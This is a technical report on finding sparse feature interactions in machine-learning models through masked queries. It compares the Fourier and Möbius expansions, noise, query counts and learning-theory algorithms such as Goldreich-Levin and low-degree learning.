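# Recovering Sparse Interactions with Fourier and Möbius Transforms

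## Masked queries and the two ways of writing out a model's interactions

In removal-based attribution, an analyst runs a machine-learning model many times, leaves out a different selection of parts each time, and infers from the changes in the output how much each part contributed. The parts may be words in a prompt, patches of an image, components inside the network, or examples in the training data. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give every part one score. That works when the parts act independently, but when they act jointly, some of the effect belongs to a pair or larger group rather than to any single member. Researchers call such a group an interaction.

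Each additional part doubles the number of possible groups, so beyond about twenty parts it is rarely practical to test them all. But if only a few groups have a noticeable effect, an algorithm can in principle find them with far fewer runs of the model. The methods that attempt this come largely from signal processing and coding theory. They start by writing the model's output as a sum, using either the Fourier expansion or the Möbius expansion.

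Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, use the example of the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". A version of the language model BERT, tuned to classify sentiment, gives the sentence a strongly positive score of +0.98. When "never" is masked, the score falls to −0.96. Individually, "never" and "fails" each lower the score, but together they raise it by more than enough to make up for that. Two separate word scores cannot express this. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, point out that a method limited to such scores gives both words positive ones, which fairly summarises their part in this sentence but is a poor guide to how either word affects the model's score on its own.

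### From a model to a function on sets

A feature is any part the analyst can remove, and n is the number of features. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, written as a string of n bits, with 1 for keep and 0 for remove. A query is one run of the model under one mask. The value function f(S) is the number the analyst reads from the model when only the features in the set S remain. The review has six words, so n = 6 and there are 2^6 = 64 masks.

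Most models cannot take an input with parts missing, so researchers must choose what to put in place of the parts they remove. For film reviews, Kang and colleagues replaced each missing word with the tokenizer's "unknown word" token. For a reading-comprehension task, they overwrote whole sentences with padding. For a model that diagnosed breast cancer from a table of measurements, they filled the gaps with values from other patients and averaged the results. In *SPEX*, they divided a photograph into a grid of 6 by 8 cells and blurred the cells they wanted to remove.

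*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this line of work, extends the same scheme from inputs to training examples and to internal components such as attention heads. Attention heads are the units of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, and a simple way to remove one is to set its output to zero. Removing a training example means retraining the model without it, so each query requires a full training run.

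The function f depends on both the model and the rule for removing parts of the input. An "unknown word" token still indicates that a word was there, and a blurred patch keeps its rough colour. Two analysts using different rules may therefore find different interactions in the same model.

The output also has to become a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the logit of one class, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues handle generated text by recording the model's answer to the full prompt, then measuring how probable that same answer is under each masked prompt. They use the negative log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token. For a true-or-false question, they instead subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". Scoring a fixed answer means that f drops even when a masked prompt leads the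 model to an equally good paraphrase.

### The Möbius and Fourier expansions

Each expansion rewrites the 2^n values of f as 2^n coefficients, one for each set T of features, without losing information.

The Möbius expansion uses ANDs. The AND of T equals 1 if the mask keeps every feature in T, and 0 otherwise. Writing I(T) for its weight and |T| for the number of features in T, the two directions are:

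f(S) = Σ I(T), over all T ⊆ S

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) f(S), over all S ⊆ T

The output is therefore the sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain no masked inputs. Masking "never" in the review removes every coefficient that involves "never" from the sum, and the rest add up to −0.96. Game theorists call I(T) the Harsanyi dividend.

The Fourier expansion uses parities. The parity of T equals +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. With F(T) as its weight:

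f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), over all T

F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), over all S

F(T) is also called the Walsh–Hadamard coefficient. Some texts, such as *PHASE* (2026), a paper on building quantum operators, omit the factor 2^(−n).

A two-feature function shows the difference. Only "never" and "fails" vary, while the other four words of the review stay in place. The published scores round to 1.0 with both words present and −1.0 with "fails" alone. The values for the other two masks, −0.6 with "never" alone and 0.2 with neither, are invented but plausible.

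| Set T | Möbius I(T) | Fourier F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0.2 | (0.2 − 0.6 − 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = −0.1 |
| never | −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8 | (0.2 + 0.6 − 1.0 − 1.0) / 4 = −0.3 |
| fails | −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 | (0.2 − 0.6 + 1.0 − 1.0) / 4 = −0.1 |
| never, fails | 1.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.8 | (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.7 |

Both columns reproduce the scores. For the sentence with both words, the Möbius coefficients add up to 0.2 − 0.8 − 1.2 + 2.8 = 1.0, and the Fourier coefficients, once their signs are applied, add up to −0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.0.

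However, the entries for "never" mean different things. The Möbius value of −0.8 is the change from adding "never" when "fails" is absent. The Fourier value is minus one half of the average change over both contexts. That average is +0.6, because "never" lowers the score by 0.8 without "fails" and raises it by 2.0 with "fails". A method that gives each word a single averaged value therefore gives "never" a positive one, even though the word lowers the score on its own.

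The two spectra carry the same information. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues list the conversion:

I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(U), over all U ⊇ T

For "never" this gives −2 × (−0.3 + 0.7) = −0.8, as in the table. A function with few nonzero coefficients in one basis can still have many in the other. Small random errors in the outputs tend to cancel in F(T), which is an average over all masks, but they accumulate in I(T), which is a sum of 2^|T| outputs with no division.

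Comparing coefficients across papers requires checking what S stands for. In this report, S is always the set of features that remain. If S were the set of removed features instead, F(T) would change sign when |T| is odd and stay the same when |T| is even. The Möbius coefficients would become different numbers, because they would describe joint absences. *SPEX* uses both conventions. Kang and colleagues introduce S as the set of masked words, but in their formula for masks a zero marks a masked word. Their example surrogate for the film review gives "impress" a coefficient of +0.37, which would mean that "impress" lowers the score on average if S were the set of remaining words.

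### Order, sparsity and faithfulness

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. The order of a function is the largest order among its non-zero coefficients, and is the same in both bases. A function is sparse if only a small number s of its coefficients differ noticeably from zero, and unlike order, sparsity depends on the basis.

If f is sparse, a short sum can stand in for it. Such a sum is a surrogate, written f̂, and its faithfulness is the share of the variation in f that it reproduces:

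R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of f, and both sums run over all masks. A perfect surrogate has R² = 1, and one that always predicts the average has R² = 0. Long inputs have too many masks to run them all, so Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random ones in *SPEX*. The main text of *Learning to Understand* instead divides by Σ f(S)², without subtracting the average, but its appendix does subtract it. The two versions agree when f averages to zero. Otherwise, the version without the subtraction gives a higher R².

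R² is easy to compute in the Fourier basis because parities are uncorrelated over random masks. The variance of f is the sum of the squares of all its coefficients except F(∅). In the two-word example, this is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.59. A surrogate without the pair term captures 0.10 of that 0.59, an R² of 0.17, and no other choice of the two single-word weights does better. Deleting the pair term from the Möbius sum lowers R² much further, to about −2.3, because the remaining terms predict −1.8 for the sentence with both words, where the true score is 1.0. ANDs overlap, so anyone who drops terms from a Möbius sum should refit the remaining weights, as Kang and colleagues do by regression.

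R² also depends on which masks it is computed over. Uniformly random masks keep each feature with probability one half, so nearly every mask of a 100-word text keeps between 35 and 65 words. A high R² on these masks means the surrogate predicts the model well when about half the words are missing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deleting one or two words from the intact text, which is often what a user wants to know.

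### Counting queries

Computing every coefficient exactly for an arbitrary f requires every value of f, which takes 2^n queries. The number of candidate interactions of a fixed order d grows more slowly, but still fast, in proportion to n^d.

| Features n | Masks 2^n | Pairs n(n−1)/2 | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
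| 100 | about 10^30 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion |

The arithmetic that follows the queries takes little time by comparison. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform processes one feature at a time. For each feature, it pairs the masks that differ only in that feature and replaces their two values, x (feature absent) and y (feature present), with x + y and x − y. After n passes and a final division by 2^n, the table contains every Fourier coefficient. This takes about n·2^n additions and subtractions. The fast Möbius transform makes the same passes but replaces the two values with x and y − x. For n = 20, about 21 million operations are needed, which take well under a second on a laptop. The million queries take 29 hours at a tenth of a second each.

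The standard n·2^n operation count is not optimal. *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms* (2022), by Josh Alman and Kevin Rao, lowered the constant in front of it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that the number of operations needed is about √n·2^n, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of n. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the theorem counts operations that each form a weighted sum of two earlier values, and that it covers the Fourier transform of every finite abelian group, which includes the Walsh–Hadamard transform but not the Möbius transform. The practical gain is small. For a table of a million values, Maier estimates a saving of at most a factor of four to five, ignoring constants. The faster circuit saves no queries, because it also starts from the complete table of outputs.

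Testing only pairs reduces the number of queries, but it can still be slow. The direct test of features i and j takes the output on the full input, subtracts the output without i and the output without j, and adds back the output without both. Doing this for every pair requires 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 queries. At n = 1,000 and one second per query, that is nearly six days for a single prompt. Each result also mixes the pair's own interaction with those of triples and larger sets, because it equals the sum of I(T) over every set T that contains both i and j.

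In a subquadratic method, the number of queries grows more slowly than n², so for large n there are fewer queries than pairs. This is possible because every output is a signed sum of all the Fourier coefficients, so each query carries a little information about every pair. If few coefficients matter, a modest number of well-chosen masks can be enough to identify them.

The promised savings in queries are for large n, and at smaller n the constants matter. At the settings Kang and colleagues used for *SPEX*, their formula gives roughly 3,840 × log₂ n queries. For n = 1,000 that is about 38,000, compared with 499,500 pairs of features. For n = 100 it is about 25,500, but there are only 4,950 pairs, so testing each pair directly would take fewer queries. However, the same 25,500 queries also cover interactions of up to about five features, and 100 features have 75 million possible sets of five.

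## Which interactions are simple in the Fourier basis and which in the Möbius basis

Sparse recovery needs more queries when more coefficients matter, and how many matter depends on the expansion. An AND of ten features has one term in the Möbius expansion but 1,024 in the Fourier expansion. The counts are reversed for a parity of ten features.

### ANDs and parities

Both counts follow from a change of variable. Let xᵢ be the mask's bit for feature i, and let zᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ, which is −1 for a kept feature and +1 for a removed one. An AND is a product of x's, and a parity is a product of z's. Substituting xᵢ = (1 − zᵢ)/2 into an AND of three features gives

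x₁x₂x₃ = (1 − z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃) / 8

and substituting zᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ into a parity of three features gives

z₁z₂z₃ = 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃ + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₃ + 4x₂x₃ − 8x₁x₂x₃

An AND of d features expands into 2^d parities, each with a coefficient of plus or minus 2^(−d). A parity of d features expands into 2^d ANDs, where an AND of k features has the coefficient (−2)^k, so the largest coefficient is 2^d in size. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) give a genetic example with two mutations as the features in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. A protein that works only with both mutations is described by one coefficient of 1 in the AND basis and four coefficients of size 1/4 in the parity basis.

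A few parities cannot approximate an AND of many features well, because the AND's Fourier coefficients all have the same magnitude. For an AND of d features, a surrogate that keeps k of the 2^d − 1 non-constant coefficients has an R² of k/(2^d − 1). With ten features, an R² of 0.9 requires 921 of the 1,023 coefficients.

A function that is sparse in one basis stays fairly sparse in the other if its interactions are low-order. If it has s terms of order at most d in one basis, it has at most s·2^d in the other, which is up to 4 times as many for pairs and 32 times as many for sets of five.

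### ORs and decision trees

An OR of d features equals 1 if the mask keeps at least one of them. It is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − xᵢ), which for three features comes to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. In general, every non-empty subset gets a Möbius coefficient of 1 or −1, for a total of 2^d − 1. The Fourier expansion is no shorter. For d = 3 the full lists are:

| Set | AND, Möbius | AND, Fourier | Parity, Möbius | Parity, Fourier | OR, Möbius | OR, Fourier |
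|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7/8 |
| each single feature | 0 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1/8 |
| each pair | 0 | 1/8 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1/8 |
| all three | 1 | −1/8 | −8 | 1 | 1 | −1/8 |

A decision tree checks one feature at a time. Whether the mask keeps that feature determines which feature the tree checks next, and each path ends at a leaf with a number. The depth d is the largest number of checks on any path. Each leaf corresponds to a product, with a factor xᵢ for every kept feature on its path and (1 − xᵢ) for every removed one. The product for a leaf with r removed features expands into 2^r ANDs, whereas the product for a leaf at depth d always expands into 2^d parities.

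Different leaves share many of these terms. The total is largest when every check in the tree uses a different feature. The whole tree then has (3^d + 1)/2 Möbius coefficients and (4^d + 2)/3 Fourier coefficients, or 14 and 22 at depth three. Neither number depends on n, so a shallow tree is sparse in both bases even if the input has thousands of features.

Sparsity also limits how many questions are needed to compute a yes-or-no function on a given input. If the function has r nonzero Möbius coefficients, the answers to the r matching AND questions are enough. *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees* (2021) quotes a stronger theorem by Sanyal that roughly √r·log r parity questions, all chosen in advance, are enough for a function with r nonzero Fourier coefficients.

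The counts for d = 10 are below. The last column applies when "kept" and "removed" trade places.

| Function | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients | Möbius coefficients after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 10 features | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OR of 10 features | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Parity of 10 features | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Decision tree of depth 10 | up to 29,525 | up to 349,526 | up to 29,525 |

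### Redundant parts and the reference state

The Möbius expansion starts from the fully masked input. I(∅) is the output there, and the other coefficients describe how the output changes as features are restored. The expansion can also start from the intact input and describe how the output changes as features are removed. The OR is false only when all its features are removed, so in this version it equals 1 minus the AND of the removals and needs only two coefficients. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) generalizes this by defining an OR coefficient as minus the AND coefficient computed with kept and removed features swapped.

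The swap only flips signs in the Fourier spectrum, so an OR of ten features has 1,024 Fourier coefficients from either starting point.

*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) presents a recovery algorithm for the version that starts from the intact set. The motivation was substitute goods, such as a laptop and a tablet that meet the same need. In the paper's auction experiment, this expansion required half as many coefficients as the Fourier expansion.

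Components of a language model are substitutes when any one of them is enough to produce the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how substitutes can make testing one component at a time misleading. Patching replaces some of a model's internal activations with those from a run on another prompt. "Noising" puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, which resembles removing parts from an intact input. "Denoising" puts clean activations into a corrupted run. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, noising A alone has no effect, but denoising A alone restores the output. If both are necessary, noising either one disrupts the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

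Real models contain backup attention heads, which take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect. Suppose the main head contributes 1, the backup contributes 0.7 only when the main head is missing, and the output is 0 without both. If we start from the intact model, removing the main head lowers the output by 0.3 and removing the backup doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 0.7 more than the sum of these effects. If we start from the model without either head, the Möbius coefficients are 1 for the main head, 0.7 for the backup and −0.7 for the pair. The corresponding Fourier coefficients are −0.325, −0.175 and −0.175, and only their signs depend on the starting point.

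Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, point out that most methods for finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour rely on noising, so they recover ORs only partly. They propose running both noising and denoising tests and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND. In their experiments, ORs typically linked backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

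Another option is to use both starting points at once. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, split a language model's output into two functions and expand one in ANDs and the other in ORs. They report that 50 to 150 interactions usually describe a prompt. In one example, an OR of "fly" and "airspace" lowers the score of the next word "rules" by 0.53. However, the two expansions together have nearly twice as many coefficients as there are outputs to explain. Many splits therefore fit equally well, so the reported interactions depend partly on how the fitting procedure rewards sparsity.

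### Noise and overlap

Suppose each query returns the true output plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The error in F(T) then has standard deviation σ/2^(n/2), while the error in a Möbius coefficient of order d has standard deviation 2^(d/2)·σ, which is about 2.8σ for order three and 32σ for order ten.

*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) gives measured values for an ion channel with all 16 combinations of four mutations. The average error in the Möbius coefficients rises from 0.05 at order zero to 0.26, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.81 at orders one to four. The paper's averaged coefficients, rescaled to match F(T), all have an error of about 0.05.

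Computing the Fourier spectrum first and converting it to Möbius coefficients reduces the error only if the analyst discards Fourier coefficients that are probably zero. Converting the complete noisy spectrum again gives an error of exactly 2^(d/2)·σ. For a function of 12 features with no interactions above order three, each Fourier coefficient has an error of σ/64. A third-order Möbius coefficient is then −8 times the matching Fourier coefficient, so its error is σ/8, compared with 2.8σ when the complete spectrum is converted.

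Dupic and colleagues simulated such a case, with 12 sites and interactions up to order three. Ordinary least squares gave identical predictions in both bases at every noise level they tried. Coefficients computed by direct subtraction from the reference explained much less of the variance. The weakness therefore comes from the subtraction formula, and a regression on ANDs avoids it. Under LASSO, the two bases are no longer equivalent, because LASSO penalises large coefficients and so does better in whichever basis suits the function.

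Regression requires a list of candidate terms, which is too long when n is large. Sparse recovery must identify which terms are present from few masks, which is easier when the terms do not resemble each other. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all masks, so their average product is zero and they are orthogonal. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) uses this orthogonality to compute each coefficient separately.

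ANDs overlap with one another. For example, whenever the AND of five features equals 1, so does the AND of any four of them. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang et al., 2026) measures this overlap by coherence, which is 0 for orthogonal terms and 1 for indistinguishable ones. If random masks keep each feature with probability p, two nested ANDs that differ by one feature have an expected coherence of √p, or 0.71 at p = 1/2. Standard guarantees for sparse recovery require a coherence of roughly 0.4, which means lowering p to 0.16.

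At that setting, though, only about one mask in 1,800 separates an AND of four features from an AND of five, and for nine and ten features it is one in 17 million. Erginbas and colleagues conclude that the masks should be adaptive, with each choice depending on earlier answers. Their calculation rules out random masks under the standard guarantees, but not carefully structured masks fixed in advance. The group-testing designs in *Learning to Understand* are of this kind, but they rely on strong assumptions about where the interactions lie.

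### Choosing a basis

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues search in the Fourier basis and convert the result afterwards. They report that their earlier Möbius algorithm fails in practice because the overlapping basis amplifies noise. *Learning to Understand* proves that this earlier algorithm tolerates noise, but the proof assumes that every measured sum of Möbius coefficients has an error of the same size. Independent errors in the queries would instead pass through alternating sums and grow with the number of outputs in each sum, which may explain why the algorithm fails in practice despite the proof. A deterministic model has no measurement error, so the "noise" here is largely small interactions that the surrogate leaves out.

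Recovering Fourier coefficients and then converting them to Möbius coefficients can miss a large AND completely. An AND of five features with weight w splits into 32 Fourier coefficients of size w/32, and if these are too small for the algorithm to detect, the converted Möbius coefficient will also be zero. Missing the AND barely lowers faithfulness, because only one random mask in 32 keeps all five features, so the term adds only about 0.03w² to the variance. On the intact prompt, however, the surrogate omits a term of size w.

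Erginbas and colleagues argue for using the Möbius basis in problems made of ANDs. Their main example is the hypergraph, a network in which one edge can join many nodes. A query returns the number of edges that lie entirely within a chosen set of nodes, so each edge is an AND of its nodes. Cooperative games have the same form if a group earns its payoff only when every member is present. They ran tests on digital circuits whose largest edges joined between 9 and 17 nodes, and on metabolic networks whose largest edges joined between 75 and 331. An AND of 75 features has about 4 × 10^22 Fourier coefficients, so a Fourier search is infeasible. Their algorithms assume exact answers, and edge counts are exact. They leave robustness to noise as an open question.

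Three of the four authors also worked on *SPEX*, and the two recommendations suit different problems. The *SPEX* experiments were designed for interactions of up to about five features. At that size, the Fourier basis needs at most 32 coefficients for an AND that takes one in the Möbius basis, and it tolerates small leftover terms. Möbius is clearly the better choice when answers are exact and edges have 75 nodes.

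Results can be reported in a different basis from the one used for the search. Poelwijk and colleagues describe a mutation that weakened a protein's binding by 2.2 kcal/mol in the natural protein but strengthened it by 1.5 kcal/mol when a second mutation was present. Averaged over all four backgrounds, it strengthened binding by 0.4 kcal/mol. They consider such averages the most informative description of a mutation's general effect. Dupic and colleagues prefer coefficients tied to a reference state when the question is how a protein evolves from a particular ancestor. Likewise, measuring the effect of deleting two sentences from a prompt requires coefficients that use the intact prompt as the reference.

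## What learning theory says about recovering low-order functions from queries

In either basis, an analyst has to find the function's large coefficients among 2^n candidates. Researchers in computational learning theory, the study of how much data and computing time it takes to reconstruct an unknown function, have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, mostly in the Fourier basis. Their results depend on whether the learner can request the output for any mask (chosen queries) or gets outputs only for randomly drawn masks (random examples). Some problems that seem intractable with random examples are easy with chosen queries, which are available to anyone who can run the model.

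The results below assume that f takes values between −1 and 1, which an analyst can arrange by dividing f by its largest possible absolute value. The squared Fourier coefficients then sum to at most 1, because their sum is the average of f². A coefficient's energy is its square, and the energy of a group of coefficients is the sum of their squares.

### Searching group by group

Goldreich and Levin published the first efficient search for large Fourier coefficients in 1989, for a problem in cryptography. *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) recounts that Kushilevitz and Mansour extended it to real-valued functions with several large coefficients. The algorithm takes a threshold θ and returns the sets T for which F(T) has absolute value at least θ. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* relates the threshold to how often a parity agrees with f when all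 outputs are 1 or −1. For example, a coefficient of 0.2 means that the parity of T matches f on 60% of masks.

The algorithm numbers the features from 1 to n and, at level k, groups all sets by which of the first k features they contain. Level 0 has a single group containing every set. At each later level, the algorithm splits every remaining group in two, according to whether the sets contain the next feature. After n levels, each group holds a single set.

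A group that contains a coefficient of size at least θ has energy at least θ², so the algorithm can drop every group with less energy without losing any such coefficient. Groups at the same level do not overlap, so their energies add up to at most 1, and at most 1/θ² of them can have energy θ² or more. For θ = 0.1, at most 100 groups remain at any level, however large n is. With 100 features, the algorithm examines at most 20,000 groups, compared with about 10^30 sets of features.

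A group can contain an enormous number of coefficients, but pairs of queries are enough to estimate its total energy. Let U be the set of early features that defines a group at level k. The analyst picks one random setting z for the later features, k+1 to n, and two independent random settings y and y′ for the first k features. The two queries use the masks (y, z) and (y′, z). The analyst multiplies the two outputs and the two values of U's parity, then averages the result over many such pairs:

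average of f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · (−1)^(|y∩U| + |y′∩U|) = Σ F(T)², over all T in the group

For a fixed z, averaging f(y, z) times the parity of U over all y cancels every coefficient outside the group. This leaves A(z), the sum of the group's coefficients with signs that depend on z. Because y and y′ are independent, the product of the two terms averages to A(z)². Averaging over z then removes the cross terms, since different parities are uncorrelated, and leaves the sum of the group's squared coefficients.

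The masks do not depend on U, so one batch of pairs works for every group at a level. They also do not depend on which groups survived earlier, so the analyst can choose all the masks in advance and run the queries in parallel.

Adding two words that have no effect to the two-word function from the film review gives a four-feature example, in which "never" is feature 2 and "fails" is feature 4. The nonzero coefficients are F(∅) = −0.1, F({2}) = −0.3, F({4}) = −0.1 and F({2,4}) = 0.7. At θ = 0.25, the algorithm drops groups with energy below 0.0625.

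| Level | Sets in the group | Energy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | without 1 | 0.60 | split |
| 1 | with 1 | 0 | drop |
| 2 | without 1 and 2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | drop |
| 2 | with 2, without 1 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 | split |
| 3 | with 2, without 1 and 3 | 0.58 | split |
| 3 | with 2 and 3, without 1 | 0 | drop |
| 4 | {2} alone | 0.09 | keep |
| 4 | {2,4} alone | 0.49 | keep |

The algorithm estimates eight energies, while the full spectrum has 16 coefficients. Each additional word with no effect would double the number of coefficients but add at most four estimates.

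Because the estimates contain sampling error, the algorithm must use a cutoff somewhat below θ², so a few more groups survive. *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states the usual guarantee that, with high probability, the output has on the order of 1/θ² sets, including every set whose coefficient has size θ or more and none whose coefficient is smaller than θ/2. *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022) proves a version of the search in which most answers are slightly off and a small share may be badly wrong.

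The search can miss large ANDs because their energy is spread over many small coefficients. A five-feature AND has 32 coefficients of size 1/32, with a total energy of about 0.031. At θ = 0.1, the algorithm drops any group with energy below 0.01. If the five features come first in the numbering, each group has an energy of 0.016 after the first split and 0.008 after the second, so the algorithm drops them all. Finding the AND requires a θ of 1/32 or less, and the number of queries grows at least as fast as 1/θ².

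*Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) cites a variant by Bshouty and colleagues that takes on the order of (n/θ²)·log(n/(δθ)) queries, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For n = 100, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 115,000 queries before multiplying by the unstated constant factor. The SPEX formula gives about 25,500 for the same n, but it assumes that the large interactions are few and of low order, while the group search has no limit on order.

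Researchers have tried the Goldreich-Levin algorithm on neural networks. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) extends it to study a network's internal representations. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applies it to TurboAE, a network that learned to encode messages, using 800 queries out of 2^100 possible inputs. The estimate settled quickly for a part of the network that should compute a parity and therefore has one large Fourier coefficient. Another part had several equally large coefficients.

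### When chance picks the masks

A learner with only random examples can't use the paired estimate, because two random masks of 100 features almost never agree on a long run of them. It can still estimate any single F(T) by averaging the output times the parity of T, but it is hard to know which T to try. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states that estimating one F(T) to within an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² queries, regardless of n.

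Linial, Mansour and Nisan's low-degree algorithm estimates a coefficient for every set of at most d features, using the same examples for each. It needs (2n^d/ε)·log(2n^d/δ) examples for an average squared error of ε (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021, *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*). The factor n^d comes from adding the squared errors of about n^d estimates, each up to 1/N after N examples. With 100 features, d = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.6 million examples. If f has order two and the model is deterministic, 5,051 chosen queries are enough to compute f exactly by testing every pair.

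A function that depends on only k of its n features is a k-junta. Trying every set of k features takes about n^k steps. In 2003, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio found an algorithm for yes-or-no juntas that takes roughly n^(0.7k) steps on random examples. If the junta has a nonzero coefficient of fairly low order, apart from the constant, that coefficient reveals some of the relevant features. Otherwise, the junta must be a sum modulo 2 of ANDs of few features, and the algorithm recovers it by solving linear equations.

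Juntas are much easier to learn when the analyst can choose the queries. Once two masks give different outputs, the analyst can run a binary search over the features on which they differ, switching half of them at a time and keeping the half that changes the output. This finds a relevant feature in about log₂ n queries, or ten for 1,000 features. But almost every word shifts a language model's output a little, so the search would often end at a word with a negligible effect. The threshold in the group search avoids that problem.

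The gap between the two kinds of access is widest for noisy sparse parity. Suppose f is the parity of three out of 1,000 features, and one answer in ten has the wrong sign. A few hundred random examples contain enough information to identify the three features. But no single feature or pair correlates with the output, so these correlations can't narrow down the 166 million possible triples. Finding the right triple appears to require testing a large share of them, and cryptographers base encryption schemes on the hardness of a closely related problem. Without the noise, Gaussian elimination on about 1,000 examples would identify the features.

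An analyst who chooses the queries can test each feature separately. For any mask, toggling feature i should reverse the sign of the output if i belongs to the parity and leave it unchanged otherwise. If one answer in ten is wrong, a single comparison is right 82% of the time. Querying sixty random masks, each as drawn and again with each feature toggled, takes about 60,000 queries. A majority vote for each feature then identifies the whole parity with less than a 1% chance of error. The votes for each feature must come from different masks, because a deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same mask.

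### Learning from about log n random masks

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili kept the low-degree algorithm's estimates but discarded the small ones. For a bounded function of order d, the number of random examples needed then grows only like log n. They didn't have to assume sparsity, because their result shows that a function with bounded outputs and low order is already close to a sparse one.

Without a bound on the output, a function's energy can be spread over many small coefficients. For example, if each of n words has an independent effect of size 1/√n, the total energy is 1, but no coefficient is large when n is large. The output of this function reaches √n when all the effects point the same way, so it violates a bound of 1. If a function of order one satisfies that bound, the sizes of its coefficients add up to at most 1, so no more than ten of them can be as large as 0.1.

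The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which dates from the 1930s, extends this to higher orders:

Σ |F(T)|^(2d/(d+1)) ≤ B_d^(2d/(d+1)), over all T

The constant B_d depends on d but not on n. The exponent is 1 for d = 1 and 4/3 for d = 2, and it approaches 2 as d grows. Because the exponent is below 2, tiny coefficients have little combined energy, however many there are. For d = 2, the coefficients smaller than s in magnitude have a combined energy of at most B₂^(4/3)·s^(2/3).

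The proof has three steps:

- The learner estimates every coefficient of order at most d from the same N random masks. All the estimates are probably within b of the truth once N is about (2/b²)·log(2M/δ), where M is the number of sets. M is about n^d, but only its logarithm counts, and that grows like d·log n.
- The learner sets every estimate smaller than b·(1 + √(d+1)) to zero. For pairs, this limit is 2.7b.
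- The inequality then bounds both sources of error. Only a limited number of coefficients can be large enough to survive, and each of them adds at most b² to the squared error. The discarded ones have little energy in total.

Choosing b to make the combined error less than ε gives

N = (e⁸d²/ε^(d+1)) · B_d^(2d) · log(n/δ)

The second step requires only that every estimate be within b of the truth. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) presents this step as a general lemma and applies it to features with more than two states, such as a word with several possible replacements.

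Growth of about log n in the number of random masks is the best possible when the allowed chance of failure is around 1/n. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili show this with two functions, one equal to the first feature and the other to the second. With log₂ n random masks or fewer, the two features have at least a 1/n chance of matching in every mask, in which case no learner can tell the functions apart.

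The dependence on d improved in 2026. The 2021 paper used a bound on B_d that grows like exp(κ√(d·log d)) for some constant κ, which gave N a factor of about exp(C·d^(3/2)·√(log d)). In September 2026, Ivanisvili's *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* proved that B_d grows no faster than d^27. *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (2026) lowered the exponent to 2.943. Substituting either bound into the formula reduces the factor to d^(O(d)) but leaves 1/ε^(d+1) unchanged.

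The constants make the formula useless as a practical estimate of how many queries are needed. For 1,000 features, d = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 118 million queries even if B₂ has its smallest conceivable value of 1, while testing every pair directly takes 500,501.

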